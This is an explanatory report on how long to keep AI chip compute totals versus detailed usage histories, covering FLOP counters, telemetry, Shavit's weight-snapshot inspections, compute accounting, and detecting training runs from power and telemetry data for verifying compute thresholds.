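# Tiered retention of AI chip logs: how long to keep compute totals and detailed usage histories

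## What AI chips can record and what tiered retention would keep

AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, are data-centre processors built to train and run neural networks. They can record how much computation they perform and when. Under tiered retention, the chips' operator keeps coarse running totals for years and deletes detailed, time-stamped histories after weeks or months. A tier is a set of records that share a level of detail and a retention period.

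The usual measure of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of these per second. Operators use AI chips mainly for training and inference. A training run produces or updates a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. The same chip can do both, so knowing how many chips a company owns is not enough to determine how it used them.

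As a running example, suppose an operator has 100,000 H100-class chips and uses 10,000 of them for 90 days on one training run, while the rest serve customers and run smaller jobs. If each of those 10,000 chips ran continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the run would total about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A real run would total less, because real runs do not keep every chip at its peak rate.

### Why anyone would ask about past chip use

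The size of a training run can have legal consequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP from October 2023 until it was revoked in January 2025. The example run would cross the EU threshold if its chips averaged only 13 per cent of their peak rate, but could not have reached the US threshold even at their peak rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them.

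The problem is harder between governments, because each side may see an advantage in cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, an auditor confirms that the registry is correct, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sketches a version in which software records the amount of computation on a certificate for each workload. If the auditor knows the number of chips, and the operator claims to have run them almost continuously, the operator can account for all that time only by disclosing every certificate. In the example, 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and the training run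 takes 21.6 million of them. An operator that hid the run would have to explain a tenth of its chip-hours some other way.

Some operators would want the records for their own defence. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, suggest that developers may wish to prove which chips trained a model and for how long, and that cloud providers may wish to show that nobody used their machines for an unreported run. They warn that some ways of building such proofs could also enable far-reaching monitoring and control of AI chips.

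All of these checks happen after the fact. A run lasts for months, and suspicion about it may not arise until the model appears or an employee talks. An auditor can then use only the records that still exist.

### The candidate records, from coarse to fine

The coarsest record is a cumulative total, a running count of FLOP, energy or active hours that only increases. It takes one number per chip, and the difference between two readings gives the work done between them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss how a chip could keep its count when it loses power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but writing to it is slow and wears it out, so a chip cannot save the count after every operation. They suggest saving it at regular intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that supplies enough energy for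 one last save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and erase nearly an hour of counted work every time.

H100s already contain counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and data movement, which engineers use for debugging and tuning. The user can reset these counters, but must not be able to reset a total kept for an auditor.

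The next type of record is a usage history, in which each entry summarises one stretch of time, called a bin. A daily history of the example run has 90 entries per chip and an hourly one has 2,160. Recording a history takes little more than recording the total, since a chip that saves its count every hour produces hourly bins if the older values are kept instead of overwritten. The closest existing equivalent is cloud providers' billing records, which show the type of chip and the chip-hours that each customer uses. Ansari rates these records as usable today, with the limitation that each provider sees only its own machines and none sees the chips that a company runs on its own premises.

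Telemetry is finer still. The word covers the readings that a chip or server reports about itself, and on NVIDIA hardware a program obtains them through the NVIDIA Management Library, or NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine NVML counters once a second:

- GPU utilisation, the percentage of time for which the processor is busy
- memory utilisation, the same measure for its memory
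- memory used
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speed of the compute units
- the clock speed of the memory
- the rate at which data leave over PCIe, the link between the chip and its host server
- the rate at which data arrive over PCIe

Taking these readings does not measurably slow the chip or require access to the model's weights or training data. None of them measures FLOP, so an auditor can add up the power readings to get energy but has to estimate the computation. Some programs profile a chip's work in more detail, but Rahman and Tajdari cite one method that adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, which rules it out for continuous logging.

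An auditor can also measure a chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply conductors of a single NVIDIA H200 and sampled it ten million times a second. Each five-second recording holds about 50 million samples, compared with five readings from one-second telemetry, but it captures only one signal instead of nine. The probe responds to changes in current and not to its steady level, so its recordings cannot be used to measure energy use.

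The most detailed records are snapshots of the model's weights, copied from the chip's memory. A chip might take one only every week or two, but each snapshot contains part of the model itself, while every other record in the list captures only the amount of work or its physical effects.

### Shavit's logging and inspection scheme

Weight snapshots are the core of a proposal from which much later work on checking chip use descends. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asked how a government could confirm that an operator had not carried out a forbidden training run, if the operator was willing to cheat but only where it could still appear compliant. (Chinchilla is a language model, and one of the training runs in Shavit's calculations.)

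In this scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level software built into the device, freezes the chip at random moments and copies the portion of the weights in its memory to the host server, where the operator stores it. The timing must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, a short value that in practice no other data will reproduce. The hash serves as a commitment, which fixes the content of the record without revealing it. The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts. If the chip sends the hash, it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges receipt.

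Meanwhile, the operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate weights. Inspectors later pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the operator must supply a transcript that leads to the weights that were hashed. The two sides then rerun parts of the training on a cluster they both trust, so the inspectors never see the raw data. The scheme also needs a registry of who owns which chips, because sampling would miss any chips in a warehouse the inspectors didn't know about.

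Shavit's worked example assumes an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day and aims for a 90 per cent probability of detecting a run within 30 days of its end. The chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in 30 days is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or about 95 per cent. In the cluster of 100,000 chips, with a tenth of them on the training run, a chip drawn at random after the run ends has a probability q of about 0.095 of holding a snapshot from the run's last 30 days. The number of chips to inspect is ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − q), which rounds up to 24. Smaller runs require far more inspections. For an operator with 100,000 chips and runs spread over a year, Shavit calculates that it takes 60 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and about 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

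Shavit offered this as a high-level design with open problems, some of them serious. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, but different programs put them in different places. AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and there is no simple way to tell such jobs from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The biggest problem was that nobody had a method of checking transcripts that was both efficient and provably hard to fool. Researchers had already defeated an early one.

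The record is split between a tiny hash, kept where the inspector can rely on it, and bulky material that the operator stores until the inspection, including intermediate weights that may take up terabytes each. The cost of storage therefore depends on how long the operator has to wait for the inspection.

### What researchers and companies have built since

Tests since then have focused on physical signals, which are much easier to collect than weights. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 different workloads on nine models of NVIDIA chip, about 117 chip-hours in all, and trained a classifier that separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, though it was less reliable against some deliberate disguises. Gargiulo and Kulp collected 1,610 power traces, 680 of them from training they had disguised as inference. Monfared and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs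 for AI Governance*, studied a more hostile setting, in which the auditor can trust neither the chip nor its host server, and looked for signs of real computation in timing and memory behaviour.

These are laboratory results. The largest machines in Rahman and Tajdari's experiments had eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. The results support the claim that such records carry information about the workload, but none of the experiments tested logging across 100,000 chips for a year.

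The cumulative total is the simplest record to describe, but the technology for recording it is among the less mature. Ansari classes on-chip metering of FLOP as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype, and repeats an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and wide deployment another four. Using existing counters would be quicker, but Ansari considers this the weakest option against an operator who means to cheat.

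The largest deployment, NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, serves another purpose. Customers install the software to monitor the health, integrity and inventory of their chips, and it can estimate where a chip is. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and NVIDIA will require it of "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Voltgrid News's *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had given no start date by the end of November 2026. The requirement is a response to smuggling and concerns a chip's identity and location, but it shows that a manufacturer can make reporting software a condition of sale, which is one way usage records could become routine.

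The tools are not yet ready for use in treaties. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because nobody can yet verify what a running data centre is doing.

### Who could hold the records

The most natural place to store a compute total is on the chip. O'Gara and colleagues want memory that only one designated component can read and write, so that the operator's programs cannot alter the count. Such memory suits a few numbers and hashes. Long histories would have to go to the host server or the operator's central storage, where space is cheap but the operator controls everything.

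That control matters if the operator is under suspicion, because the operator would then hold the evidence about its own conduct. If the suspect is a customer renting chips, the cloud provider is a reasonably independent record-keeper. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that providers already collect usage data for billing and fraud detection, and typically set specific retention policies for different kinds of record.

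Today, as Gargiulo and Kulp stress, software under the operator's control reads the NVML counters. That software could report made-up values, or replay readings from an innocent job while a hidden one runs. Rahman and Tajdari accept this point, and their result holds only if the hardware supplies three safeguards: a way to read the counters that the operator cannot alter, signed transmission with protection against replay, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. A retention schedule cannot correct records that were false when they were made.

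An auditor could hold the records instead, either on a trusted server, as in Shavit's scheme, or by owning the instrument, as with the external probe. The operator could not then secretly delete them. But the auditor would hold other people's secrets, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a body with such access would attract attackers even if it never misused that access. The fleet-management software already in use avoids some of this risk because NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who runs it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

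### Keeping totals and deleting detail

There seems to be no published schedule for the tiered retention of AI chip records, though the literature is scattered and this report may have missed one. The idea combines separate proposals for lasting counters (O'Gara and colleagues), one-second telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari), and small hashes that stand in for bulky data (Shavit). None of these works specifies retention periods.

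The EU AI Act offers a loose parallel. Although it applies to AI systems rather than chips, it sets very different retention periods for summary and detailed records. Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation for ten years, but automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months (*Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, 2026).

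The most obvious reason to do the same for chips is storage. The example cluster has 100,000 totals to keep, and that number doesn't grow as the chips run. Telemetry at one reading per second from each chip adds 8.64 billion readings a day. The operator can shrink the telemetry with a roll-up, which replaces many detailed entries with one summary. For example, an hourly average can replace 3,600 one-second readings.

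Operators are more likely to cite the risk of exposure than the cost of storage as a reason to delete detailed histories. These histories show how a company's work varies over time, and companies fear for their trade secrets. O'Gara and colleagues also argue that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push rival developers to move faster with less regard for safety. They want mechanisms that disclose only narrowly specified data. Deleting a detailed history saves on storage and also ensures that it cannot leak later.

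Investigations, by contrast, may benefit from keeping detailed histories longer. A total of 2,160 active hours could come from 90 unbroken days of training or from about a year of inference at six hours a day. Time-stamped detail might distinguish the two, but only if someone asks for it before the deletion date. Once the operator has reduced a detailed history to a summary, which it can do at any time, it cannot recover the detail.

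## What long-kept compute totals can show

After an operator has deleted its detailed histories, an investigator still has the totals. How much they prove depends mainly on the size of the operator compared with the size of the run in question. The arithmetic is short:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak rate that it achieves while working. In the running example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, work for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds). At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about three times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under a third of the revoked US threshold of 10²⁶.

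A chip that reliably counted its own FLOP would make the formula unnecessary, but Ansari found no working prototype of such a meter. Anyone who wants a total today therefore has to calculate it from active hours, and both rates in the formula, peak speed and utilisation, are open to error. The peak depends on the number format. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the H100 at 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers, about twice the figure used here. Utilisation varies far more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the workload, the hardware and the programmers' skill, although training runs commonly reach about 50 per cent.

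### When a total settles the question

A training run cannot use more computation than its chips performed. If the compute total for a group of chips over some period is below a threshold, every run done entirely on those chips in that period is also below it.

Suppose an operator's 5,000 chips performed a total of 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, equivalent to running continuously at 40 per cent utilisation. An auditor can conclude that no run confined to those chips in that year reached 10²⁶ FLOP, without knowing anything about the operator's models or customers. But the auditor can't tell from the total whether any run crossed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because 5,000 chips can perform that much computation in about two months.

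| Chips (40% utilisation) | Total for one year | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 579 | 5,787 |
| 5,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 58 | 579 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.9 | 29 |

For the operator with 100,000 chips, a total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP shows almost nothing about how the chips were used. It is consistent with one enormous training run, 40 runs the size of the example, or a year of inference with no training. It rules out only a run that used more compute than the total. Other records are needed to distinguish training from inference.

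The 5,000-chip result also depends on how the auditor got the total. If the chips counted their own FLOP, the result is firm. If the auditor knows only that the chips were active all year, the safe assumption is that they ran at peak speed. That gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is too high to rule out a run of 10²⁶. To rule one out, the auditor would have to assume that average utilisation stayed below about 63 per cent, which is plausible for training but is an engineering judgement rather than a measurement.

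Even crude compute totals are useful. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that a cloud provider's billing records are enough to tell whether a run above a given size was possible. Customers would find these records difficult or impossible to falsify. If such a run was possible, the provider has grounds to look more closely.

The dates of the readings also matter, because a cumulative total never goes down. After 19 months, the 5,000 chips will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP even if they only answered customers' questions, so an operator that kept only the latest reading could no longer clear itself. Yearly readings are better, but a run from July to the following June would span two of them, and the auditor would have to allow for most of both years' computation having gone to that run. With monthly readings, the auditor can add up just the months the suspected run covered.

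### Totals for a fleet, a chip and a customer

A fleet total combines all of an operator's chips in one number. Per-chip totals contain more information, because an auditor can add them up for any group of chips. One chip at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. If the operator with 100,000 chips kept them in 20 buildings of 5,000, and no run could span two buildings, the per-chip totals would show that the chips in each building had done too little computation for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The fleet total could not show this.

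The argument depends heavily on the second "if". Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out one large run together, and that a government trying to hide a run would have good reason to split it up. An auditor who wants to treat the buildings separately therefore needs some evidence about the network between them, which per-chip totals don't contain.

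A per-customer total shows how much compute one customer used, which can't be read from a cloud provider's fleet total because the provider's chips may serve thousands of unrelated customers. A provider with a fleet total of 1.3 × 10²⁷ may have no customer above 10²⁵.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit built on such totals. It is meant for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, in case the agency limits how much computation foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. The provider gathers its allocation logs and billing records, applies the formula above to each job, and adds up the results for each customer. It then checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed and reports the totals twice a year. A provider that cannot measure utilisation may assume a default value or estimate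 the FLOP from power consumption.

The reported total depends heavily on the default utilisation rate. If the provider assumes 40 per cent and the customer achieved 60, a run of 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP is reported as 3.1 × 10²⁵. A cautious auditor would set the default high and accept that some customers' totals will be overstated.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit's likely effectiveness as medium and consider it fairly intrusive. They suggest limiting it to heavy users in jurisdictions where the risk of prohibited use is high. As of July 2026, the audit had no legal basis because US export rules did not directly regulate access to cloud computing. However, the agency could make such a limit a condition of a chip export licence.

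A customer can also keep a large run from showing up in any per-customer total by splitting it among several providers. Two operators with 5,000 chips each could both report 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the year. Each total would be too low for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on that operator's chips alone, but the combined total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information through a system similar to the one banks use to exchange signs of fraud. For that to work on old records, the providers would have to keep their totals for the same length of time and for matching periods, and be able to recognise the same customer under different names.

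### Counting FLOP in practice

The examples so far have not distinguished between model FLOP and hardware FLOP, which can differ considerably in training. Model FLOP are the operations that the training calculation requires, each counted once. Hardware FLOP are all the operations that the chip performs, including repeats. Repeats are common because training works through the model forwards and then backwards, and the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Engineers often choose to recompute these results because fetching them from memory can take longer.

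Suppose a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the chips' counters show 1.5 × 10²⁵. Both figures may be right, because the developer counted the operations the model needed, while the counters recorded all the operations the chips performed. Any rule based on a threshold has to specify which count applies. Any record kept for years needs a label identifying the count, since someone reading it in 2035 won't be able to tell from the number alone.

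The difference between hardware FLOP and model FLOP matters little when an auditor only checks a total against a threshold. Hardware FLOP is never lower than model FLOP, so if the hardware total is below the threshold, the model total is too. The difference matters more when the auditor tries to account for the whole total, because the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be recomputation or an undeclared run.

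Estimating compute from power is harder. In principle, an auditor can multiply a chip's power draw at each moment by the number of operations it performs per joule, and add up the results. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists many things that change the operations per joule, including the number format, the amount of traffic to and from memory, the clock speed, the cooling and the chip's age. The time of day also has an effect. While training its Llama 3 models, Meta noticed that throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. Measuring a whole data centre takes fewer meters than measuring each chip, but the auditor then has to subtract the energy used by the ordinary processors, the network equipment and the cooling.

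The same power reading may also fit several workloads with different FLOP counts. The paper gives an example of how an operator could exploit this. One server could have done either 100 FLOP of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second could have done either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator does the 200-FLOP job on each server, for a total of 400, but claims the 100-FLOP job on each. This gives it enough work to satisfy the auditor and another 200 FLOP that it did not report. The paper suggests rejecting claimed combinations that waste so much capacity, because an operator that really wanted 100 of A and 100 of B would have swapped the jobs between the servers.

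An auditor can tolerate more error when the estimated total is further from the threshold. For the operator with 5,000 chips, the true total would have to be 59 per cent above the estimate before a run of 10²⁶ became possible, so a rough estimate from power use would probably be enough. For an operator whose estimated total was 9.5 × 10²⁵, the auditor would need a much more accurate measurement.

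### Comparing totals with declared work

Compute accounting, the comparison of declared work with everything that the chips did, can get more out of the total for a large fleet. (*Governing Through the Cloud* uses the term differently, for estimating how much computation a customer used.)

One version of the comparison in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses chip-hours. The auditor divides the declared model FLOP by the FLOP a chip would perform in an hour at high but realistic utilisation to get the chip-hours the work should have taken. The utilisation estimate has to be high because otherwise an operator with unusually efficient software could finish its declared work early and secretly use the spare hours.

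That caution burdens honest operators. Suppose all 100,000 chips in the running example spend the 90 days on declared work at 40 per cent utilisation, but the auditor assumes 50. The chips were active for 216 million hours, but at the assumed rate the declared work would account for only about 173 million. The remaining 43 million hours would be enough for a run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eight times the EU threshold. Over a full year, the gap would grow to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the auditor assumes 40 per cent instead, the gap disappears, but an operator that secretly reached 50 could then hide a run of 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 90 days. The proposed remedies are to model achievable utilisation more precisely and to help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

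Another version starts from an estimate of hardware FLOP and multiplies the declared model FLOP by an agreed allowance for recomputation. For the run with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the counters and 10²⁵ declared, an allowance of 1.5 explains everything. But an operator that avoided recomputation could then hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of other work behind it. With no allowance there is nothing to hide behind, but honest developers would have to stop recomputing, which would make training substantially less efficient. Inference is easier to handle this way because it does not normally involve recomputation. (A third version compares the chips' power draw over time with the pattern expected for each workload, which takes far more detailed records than a total.)

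Both calculations assume that the declared work happened. An operator hiding a run has a reason to exaggerate its other work, because it has to explain the hours the run used. It could declare the same job twice, or submit programs padded with calculations it never ran. It could also declare inference whose outputs it could predict with little compute, without running the full model. To catch this, an auditor could look for near-duplicates, inspect the code for useless steps, and rerun a sample of the work while checking the intermediate results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers padding the hardest of these to detect.

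The paper does not discuss what this means for retention. If an operator keeps its total for ten years but deletes its declarations after three months, an auditor in the tenth year can still compare the total with a threshold but can no longer subtract the declared workloads from it. A list of workloads with the FLOP of each would be short enough to keep and would let the auditor redo the subtraction. An auditor would still have to check that the workloads were real while the underlying data existed, and record the result.

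### Tying FLOP to a particular model

Legal thresholds apply to the computation used to develop a model, but none of the totals discussed so far is for a single model. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer with its own data centre claims that 80 per cent of its computation goes to inference and 20 per cent to training, when the whole data centre is working on one training run. The total would be the same if the claim were true. The developer could also describe the stages of one long run as unrelated smaller runs.

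*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would issue receipts recording what data the chip processed and how much computation that took. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a set of weights, the receipt for those weights would give the total, X + Y + Z. A further receipt for outsiders could state only that the total was below some limit.

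The adding up is less simple than it looks, because chips in a training run pass intermediate results back and forth. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back marked 3,000. If the first chip simply adds the incoming figure to its own, it arrives at 5,000. To prevent this, the guarantee processors keep a separate entry for every chip:

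1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor starts a new session with its count at zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches its complete list of sessions and their FLOP counts.
3. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are new to it. For those it already has, it keeps the higher count.
4. When data such as finished weights leave the cluster, a signed copy of the list goes with them, and the sum of its entries is the FLOP that could have contributed to them.

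For a cluster with a million sources the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

Data from outside the cluster are a weak point, since an operator could disguise the results of an earlier run as training data, bring them in and restart the count from zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data or, failing that, that the system accept only data that already existed some months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, an operator would need at least 30 months to build up to 10²⁷ FLOP in stages. Petrie and Aarne also acknowledge that the count may miss computation whose results never left the chip, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

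Receipts could also strengthen compute accounting. A developer could combine the receipts for everything its chips did to show that no workload contributed to a run above the threshold, and that the workloads together add up to the capacity of its data centres. A model's final receipt is little more than a signed number, so an operator could keep it as long as any other total.

All of this is still at the design stage. Petrie and colleagues describe their mechanisms as rough sketches and are not confident that every one is practical. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if a manufacturer began building the technology into its chips, those chips would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might be able to undo it more easily.

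### Whether totals are too coarse

A general objection to relying on totals is that covert development differs from ordinary business in exactly the features that adding up removes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes a similar point about classifying workloads from high-level measurements such as power draw. It judges that information too coarse to fully achieve any of its verification goals, and a total is even coarser.

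The objection is only partly right for a rule that sets a FLOP threshold. The example of the operator with 5,000 chips shows that a total can be conclusive, and its coarseness is then an advantage because the operator discloses so little. Totals are less useful when the forbidden amount is small compared with the fleet's capacity. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP makes up 8 per cent of a year's work for 100,000 chips, and careful compute accounting might reveal a gap of that size. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP makes up 0.8 per cent, which is less than the variation Meta saw between times of day, so estimates based on power or hours are unlikely to reveal it. An auditor would need either exact counters and verified declarations, or receipts like those Petrie and Aarne propose.

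The objection does hold for rules about what a model is or does, such as a ban on training with certain biological data or a requirement for safety tests before release. Two runs with the same FLOP count add the same amount to the total, whatever data went into them. A low total isn't reassuring either, since Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not take an exceptional amount of computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that more efficient algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability, so even a well-chosen threshold becomes a worse guide to danger over time. Receipts that include hashes of the training data could help with these rules, but they would record more than a total.

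Even under such rules, an auditor can use compute totals to detect a false account. If an operator claims that 10,000 chips were idle for 90 days, but each chip's counter rose by 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP during that time, the auditor can show that the claim is false years later with two readings per chip.

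## What detailed usage histories add to an investigation

Two counter readings per chip can show that 10,000 chips were heavily used over 90 days, but not that they were running the same workload. Before comparing that work with a legal threshold, an investigator has to find out when it began and ended, which chips were used together, whether it was training, and whether jobs the operator lists separately were one run.

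A usage history can help with all of these questions, but some need much narrower bins than others. No experiment seems to have compared bin widths across all of them, so the widths below are based on both test results and arithmetic.

| Question | Widest bin likely to answer it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| On which dates did the run begin and end? | One day | Lasting changes in activity or power |
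| Which chips worked together? | One hour for a history of several weeks, five minutes for a history of a day | Stoppages at the same times |
| Was the work training? | One second, the widest in the tests below | Patterns across several counters |
| Did separate sites work on one run at the same time? | One second, in simulation only | Power that rises and falls together |
| Did one job continue another? | None is enough, though hourly bins can show the handover | The same chips stopping and restarting |

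### Dates and groups of chips

An investigator can normally tell when a job started only to within one bin. Daily bins are usually good enough for a 90-day run. One day of the example run accounts for about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the total, so an error of a day at each end makes little difference. Narrower bins matter more if a new rule took effect the week the job started.

If the history records active minutes and a chip was idle beforehand, the investigator can work out when it started more precisely than the bin width allows. A chip that was active for 9 hours and 40 minutes on its first day, and ran without a break through midnight, must have started at about 14:20. This doesn't work for a chip that was already busy with something else.

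Chips training a model together have to keep pace with one another, which can help an investigator work out which chips belonged to the same group. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of a batch of data. The chips then exchange results and update the weights before starting again. One slow chip delays all the others, and a failure can stop the whole job. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power drawn by a large cluster can fall by 80 to 95 per cent in a fraction of a second. This happens every few seconds at the end of an iteration, and every few minutes when the chips save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights), restart or hit a fault.

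Chips in the same job should stop and restart at the same times. Suppose a run and an unrelated job each stop 60 times in 90 days. If the stoppages are random, the expected number of coincidences is about 60 × 60 divided by the number of time bins, which is 1.7 for hourly bins and 0.14 for five-minute bins. Chips in the same job would share all 60 stoppages, so hourly bins are enough to tell the two jobs apart.

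A shorter history needs narrower bins. With one day of records and five stoppages in each job, we would expect about one coincidence by chance in hourly bins, which is uncomfortably close to the five that would occur if every stoppage matched. In five-minute bins, we would expect 0.09. With either bin width, shared stoppages do not prove that the jobs are related, because a power failure or scheduled maintenance can stop unrelated jobs together.

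The quickest way to group chips is to check the log of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to them. Telemetry often doesn't identify the job. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) uses a month of readings, taken every ten seconds, from Perlmutter, a US research supercomputer with 7,168 NVIDIA A100 chips. Each reading recorded the time, server and chip, but not the job number. The researchers matched the readings to the scheduler's start and end times, which let them analyse 75,703 jobs.

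If an operator keeps its telemetry but deletes the scheduler log, an investigator has to group the chips by their behaviour. The log alone isn't enough either, because the operator writes it and could falsify it. An investigator can check the log against the chips' histories.

### Why a rhythm needs two readings per cycle

Training also produces a much faster pattern, in which power rises and falls once per iteration because chips draw more power while they compute than while they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations of about one cycle per second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a range of one to ten seconds per iteration.

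A meter has to take at least two readings per cycle to detect a repeating pattern, so that it can catch both the high part and the low part. Suppose a chip's power is high for two seconds and then low for two. A meter that takes a reading every four seconds always catches the same point in the cycle, so the power appears constant. If it takes a reading every five seconds, each reading falls one second later in the cycle than the last, and the power appears to rise and fall every 20 seconds, a false rhythm called aliasing. Exactly two readings per cycle can also fail if both fall where a smooth wave crosses its average, so a meter should take readings somewhat more often than that.

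A bin usually holds an average instead of a single reading, and averaging weakens the rhythm further. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a standard formula for the fraction of a smooth wave's swing that survives:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

Here f is the number of cycles per second and τ is the length of the bin in seconds. For a four-second iteration (f = 0.25), one-second bins keep 90 per cent of the swing, five-second bins keep 18 per cent, and five-minute bins keep at most 0.4 per cent. Bins exactly as long as the cycle keep none of the swing, because each one contains the same mixture of high and low power. One-second averages would therefore erase the swing of a one-second iteration.

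Kimpson and colleagues tested how well an outside meter could detect training from the power supply of a simulated data centre. Iterations in the simulated runs took about a second. In real runs, a hot or faulty chip can slow the whole job for hours, so the researchers used a program that tracks iterations as their length changes. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96 per cent of large training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings where inference took the place of the large run. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second.

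The program detects a regular rhythm, not training as such. Other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it.

### Telling training from other work

An investigator whose readings are too slow to follow each training iteration can use other signs of training. Rahman and Tajdari's one-second readings are too slow to follow a one-second iteration, but they cover nine counters, not just power.

The researchers collected 1,404 runs, of which 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They cut the readings into short windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, measures of spread, how closely a signal resembled itself a few seconds earlier, and how quickly memory use was growing. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, then classified each window as training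 or something else.

The classifier reached its 98.2 per cent accuracy with 30-second windows, on runs that were not in its training data. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. With five-second windows, accuracy was 98.15 per cent. When Rahman and Tajdari left one of the nine chip models out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on undisguised work on that model stayed above 99 per cent.

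In this experiment, a 30-second window contained 30 separate readings of each counter, and a five-second window contained five. The result means that an investigator needs only a few seconds of one-second data. It does not show whether a single average for each five-second or 30-second period would be enough, and Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work.

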